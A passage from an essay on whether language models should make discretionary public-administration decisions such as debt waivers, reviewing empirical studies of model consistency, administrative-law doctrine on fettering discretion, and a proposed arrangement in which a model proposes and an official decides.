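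Models can look beyond a rule's wording in simpler cases. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) compared models with people on problems much like Hart's vehicles in the park. In one, a flat bans shoes to keep the floor clean, and a visitor walks in wearing brand new ones. This breaks the rule's wording but not its purpose. The study found evidence that models grasp how people apply such rules, but one model's answers varied less than those of a comparable group of people. A claimant with an unusual argument may find one official among many who accepts it, but a single model may give her the same answer every time.

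### Models on welfare cases

A Polish study is closer to the work of a benefits agency. Polish disability boards decide whether a person needs constant or long-term care because of a "significantly limited ability to live independently". This depends on whether she can meet her "basic life needs" without help. For *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency*, Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026) gave fictional cases of autism, ADHD and similar conditions to 18 physicians, 17 psychologists and seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

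The researchers changed the order of the facts in some cases and the photograph in others, but neither change had a significant effect on the experts or the models. The physicians and psychologists rated people's abilities similarly but differed on who needed care. Each expert judged ten cases, and on average the physicians found a need for care in 3.7 of them and the psychologists in 5.4. Most physicians took "basic life needs" to mean needs such as eating, washing and dressing, while most psychologists also included communication and relationships. The models granted support about as often as the physicians and mostly defined the term as the physicians did.

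Wodziński and colleagues also report that neither the experts' nor the models' ratings of ability matched their decisions about support. The study included so few people and models that it could have missed a real connection. The models described themselves as much readier than the experts to admit error, but this had no measurable link with how consistently they decided. An agency should therefore not treat a model's modest wording as a safeguard.

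The clearest failures of consistency come from much weaker models. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) tested two small models by having each rank the same homeless households in St. Louis by vulnerability twice. For families, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.13 for one model and 0.28 for the other, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The study used small models because the records were confidential and could not leave the researchers' own computers. An agency with the same restriction may not be able to use the models that did well in Posner and Saran's experiments.

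Pokharel and colleagues also tested eight models, most of them larger, on ten pairs of households whose data were already public. The models chose which household in each pair should get a scarce place in transitional housing. Given only each household's predicted risk of becoming homeless again, seven models tended to favour the lower-risk household, while GPT-3.5 Turbo nearly always favoured the higher-risk one. Either choice is defensible, but American policy on homelessness puts the most vulnerable first. If a city had let a model choose without telling it about that policy, switching suppliers could have changed which households the city prioritised.

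Models may also miss relevant facts in a long file. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study with a large Canadian child welfare agency, found that models could trace themes through a case but could not correctly identify which notes concerned the family's goals. They did worse as cases became more complex.

These studies no longer support a general claim that machines cannot apply a vague legal term. The best models in the studies apply such a term at least as consistently as experienced people do, and GPT-6, which wrote the perfect tax program in the test by Han and colleagues, is newer than all of those models. But the studies measure whether a model follows the law, agrees with people or repeats its answers, and none shows that a model uses discretion well. A debt waiver decision has several lawful answers, so a model could do well on all three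 measures and still be far too harsh.

### Choosing when there is no right answer

Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026) presents Eric Alston and William Lehr's newer version of the inability argument. They say that nobody can reduce judgement to computation when the law rests on values that people dispute and keep renegotiating. This happens when a case is new, when the legal standard does not settle it even though the facts are clear, or when the decision-maker must weigh things that have no common measure.

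If the city's residents disagree about how much mercy debtors deserve, more computing power will not end the disagreement, and an official has no method for ending it either. The official can only choose one of the lawful outcomes, and a model can also choose in the sense that it can produce one. Alston and Lehr's argument is therefore stronger as a point about who is entitled to choose for the city than about who is able to.

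The law can give a machine formal authority to decide. *Regulating by Robot* (Coglianese and Lehr, 2017) argued that American agencies could use machine learning without breaking existing administrative or constitutional law. When Congress gives an agency power, it must supply a principle to guide the agency's choices. An algorithm needs even more precise guidance, because people have to state its goal mathematically. Courts also judge a procedure partly by its risk of error, which an agency can measure. *A New 'Machinery of Government'?* (2023), which Miller wrote as the New South Wales Ombudsman, similarly considers how established principles of administrative law apply to automation.

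A language model does not fit the first part of this argument well. Coglianese and Lehr had in mind an algorithm that predicts something its designers have defined, such as which factories will break pollution rules. The city cannot define a fair waiver mathematically, so it would have to instruct the model in words, and the way the model balances illness against cost would come largely from its developer's training. A defender could reply that the city does not form its new caseworkers' values either, but guides them and checks their work, as it could with a model. That is a good reply about supervision, but a caseworker can also explain herself to a council committee and lose her job if she abuses her power.

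In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American law professor Aziz Huq examined whether accuracy, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning, or harm to others justified a general right to a human decision. He concluded that none did, and he preferred a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision. A system is well calibrated if its predictions match what happens. For example, about 30 per cent of the people it gives a 30 per cent chance of missing a court date should miss it.

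A waiver has no right answer against which to calibrate a system. Aziz Huq can reply that he based the limits of machine decisions on what predictive tools can technically do, so a choice with nothing to predict may fall outside those limits. His argument is therefore strongest against demands for a human in every case, even where the law requires only a prediction. It gives much less support to automating a waiver.

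People, like AI systems, may give reasons that did not motivate their decisions. Posner says of AI systems that "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions", according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report on a lecture he gave in April 2026. But the judges in the war crimes experiment never mentioned sympathy in their reasons either, although it seems to have influenced them. The more important difference is that an official can be made to answer for a decision afterwards. For close cases, Posner wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". If a debtor's lawyer asks an official why she gave so little weight to an illness, she has to defend that choice or admit a mistake. A model can produce an answer to the same question, but nobody is thereby defending the choice or admitting a mistake.

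AI systems may give people a better chance to explain their circumstances than critics expect. Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, suggested in a 2024 speech that AI could put the individual "into a conversation with the administration" and let the state respond to individual needs instead of treating everyone in a category alike. A debtor could explain her situation to a model at any hour, in her own language and at any length. She may still want a person to understand what the debt has done to her family, and a faster or more accurate system would not give her that.

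### When nobody intends the harm

A human decision-maker is hardest to replace as the person who answers for the result. In a later speech, Sales (2025) observed that when even well-informed people cannot predict what a program will do, the machine seems to stand between human agency and the outcome. *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration* likewise argues that algorithmic tools can obscure responsibility and mishandle unusual cases. Sometimes a government may not even know there is something to answer for. In the Federal Court of Australia's *The Future of Administrative Discretions*, Justice Melissa Perry noted that there was no effective way to track where agencies were using automated decisions.

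*Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Evil* (Young, Himmelreich and colleagues, 2021) examines the danger of "administrative evil", serious harm that ordinary people do through an organisation without recognising it as harm, because each of them is just doing a job. The article attributes this partly to a lack of information, since an agency may buy a system whose quality it cannot judge and then be unable to see how the system behaves. Such a system could refuse too many waivers even though the supplier met the contract, the manager met the target and no official refused anyone.

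But officials can do this sort of harm without AI. In the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, people made many of the decisions that ruined parents. Young and colleagues accept that AI can reduce the danger as well as increase it, and a system that records every decision could expose a pattern that separate officials would miss. Still, people inside an organisation can object. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the Dutch tax administration, warned in a memo that the administration had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on the memo, but it later helped show what they had known. An agency that removes its officials needs to give someone else the job of looking for such harm and the power to stop the system.

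Janina Boughey, an Australian administrative lawyer, points out in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. If the city relies on human review to make up for automated refusals, that review may be overloaded just when people need it. More complaints may be a good sign, because people who could never have written an appeal can now do so, but each of them still needs an answer. The city should therefore budget for more reviewers before it automates.

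Boughey also mentions the worry that students who rely on AI will fail to develop skills in research, writing and critical thinking. The same could happen to officials. An official who decides only two waivers a year, because a model handles the rest, may no longer have the experience she needs to judge them well.

Goldsmith and Yang are more hopeful about officials. They think AI can take over routine work and give front-line staff better information, so that staff exercise more discretion and leave a clearer record of it. Goldsmith and Yang call this "accountable discretion". An official considering a waiver could ask a model to find similar past cases, question its answer and then decide for herself. Their argument is mainly conceptual, though, and Gosciak and colleagues found that the caseworkers they tested often could not tell good suggestions from bad ones.

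Goldsmith and Yang themselves cite a Dutch study of subsidies in which a computer system recorded social workers' decisions but not how much discretion they had used. A log of officials' clicks would omit the same information. To make discretion more accountable, officials have to record what they considered and why it mattered, at least when they could reasonably have chosen differently.

### The rule against fettering discretion

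English and Australian law forbid an official to *fetter* a discretion, which means applying a policy so rigidly that she no longer considers individual cases. She may still have a policy. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), the government could pay grants towards new equipment but refused them for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the refusal. Lord Reid said that an authority with many similar applications could adopt a policy so precise that it amounted to a rule, as long as it was willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

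Australia's social security department refused unemployment benefit to Karen Green, a Tasmanian school leaver, because its manual required recent school leavers to wait until the summer holidays ended. In *Green v Daniels* (1977), a High Court judge held that the department should have considered whether she herself met the conditions in the statute.

Under the rule against fettering discretion, the legal question is whether something new in a debtor's file could change the result. Letting one model decide every case would not by itself break this rule. A city's only waiver officer would also decide every case, probably in much the same way each time. A language model can read an explanation that the form has no field for, so it may fetter discretion less than a program with a fixed limit on waivers.

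The city could still break the rule, for example by giving the model an instruction without exceptions, such as never to waive more than £300. This raises the same problem as an official applying a rigid policy. If the instruction is also secret and contradicts the published guidance, it may be unlawful on that ground too. In *Lumba* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held that the Home Office had acted unlawfully by detaining foreign prisoners under an unpublished policy that contradicted its published one.

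The city might also keep an official who always adopts the model's answer, but if the law gave the choice to the official, she would not be making it. The Australian legal scholar Yee-Fui Ng discusses a system in Nevada that raises this problem in Australian Public Law's *Combatting the Code book forum* (2025). Ng objects that the AI makes the real decision and people become "error-checkers rather than decision-makers", and she thinks the rule against fettering applies directly.

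The third way is harder to detect, because a model may have a fixed tendency that nobody wrote down. Suppose a model always interprets "basic life needs" as eating, washing and dressing, as most of those in the Polish study did. A woman who can do all three but cannot make herself understood would be refused, however good her evidence was. A Polish physician might refuse her too, but a psychologist on the appeal board might not. If the same model heard her appeal, it would probably refuse her again.

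Courts developed the rule for policies that people had adopted, so a judge might not treat an unintended tendency in a model as a policy. But the effect on the woman is the same, and the agency can test for it. It could take 100 refused files, add to each a fact that the law makes relevant, such as a child's serious illness, and run them again. Some results should stay the same, because some debtors could still afford to pay. But if no result changes, the model is almost certainly giving that fact no weight.

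### A model proposes and an official decides

An agency could let a model propose a result within published guidance, issue favourable results automatically where the law allows it, and have an official decide every case that is contested or might go against the person. Suppose a city receives 1,000 waiver requests a year, and the model proposes a full waiver in 600. Officials would decide the other 400 and a random sample of 60 from the 600. At half an hour each, these 460 requests would take 230 hours, compared with 500 hours for all 1,000.

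In many places this would need new legislation. Section 35a of the German act would bar the 600 automatic waivers, and Finland's limit to predefined rules would exclude a language model. Covilla reports that Estonia considered a law allowing software to make discretionary decisions if internal guidelines listed its options. Critics objected that the proposal left out machine learning and ignored situations where human judgement is essential. Sending contested and adverse cases to an official would partly answer the second criticism.

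The arrangement protects a debtor from refusal by a machine alone, but the model still decides how generous the city is. Reviewing the 60 random files helps officials catch waivers that are too generous, since no debtor will complain about those. It also keeps officials familiar with ordinary successful requests, which they can compare with the doubtful ones. The council should set the guidance in public and decide whether the overall pattern of decisions is acceptable, so that someone elected can answer for it.

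In Britain, Article 22C would give the 540 people who received automatic waivers the right to contest them, though few would want to. Because of the gap Samiul Huq points out, the 400 people whose cases went against them, or might have, would lack that right if the official was meaningfully involved. The city should promise everyone the same information and the same chance to reply.

Sending contested cases to an official helps only if the city can recognise them. A debtor can ask for a person, and the city could also run a second model and refer cases where the two disagree. Agreement would prove little, since most of the models in the Polish study read a vague term in the same narrow way. The city should also rewrite some requests to be more or less fluent without changing the facts. If the proposals change, debtors who use AI to write their requests may be getting waivers that others in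 the same position do not.

The official should read the request before she sees the model's proposal, because she might otherwise defer to it. She can use the model to check dates or find comparable cases, but she should write the deciding reasons herself. If she refuses a waiver to a father who has just lost his job, she should explain why he should still repay. The model might draft the same explanation in better prose, but if he asked it to reconsider, he could not expect anyone to be responsible for its answer.
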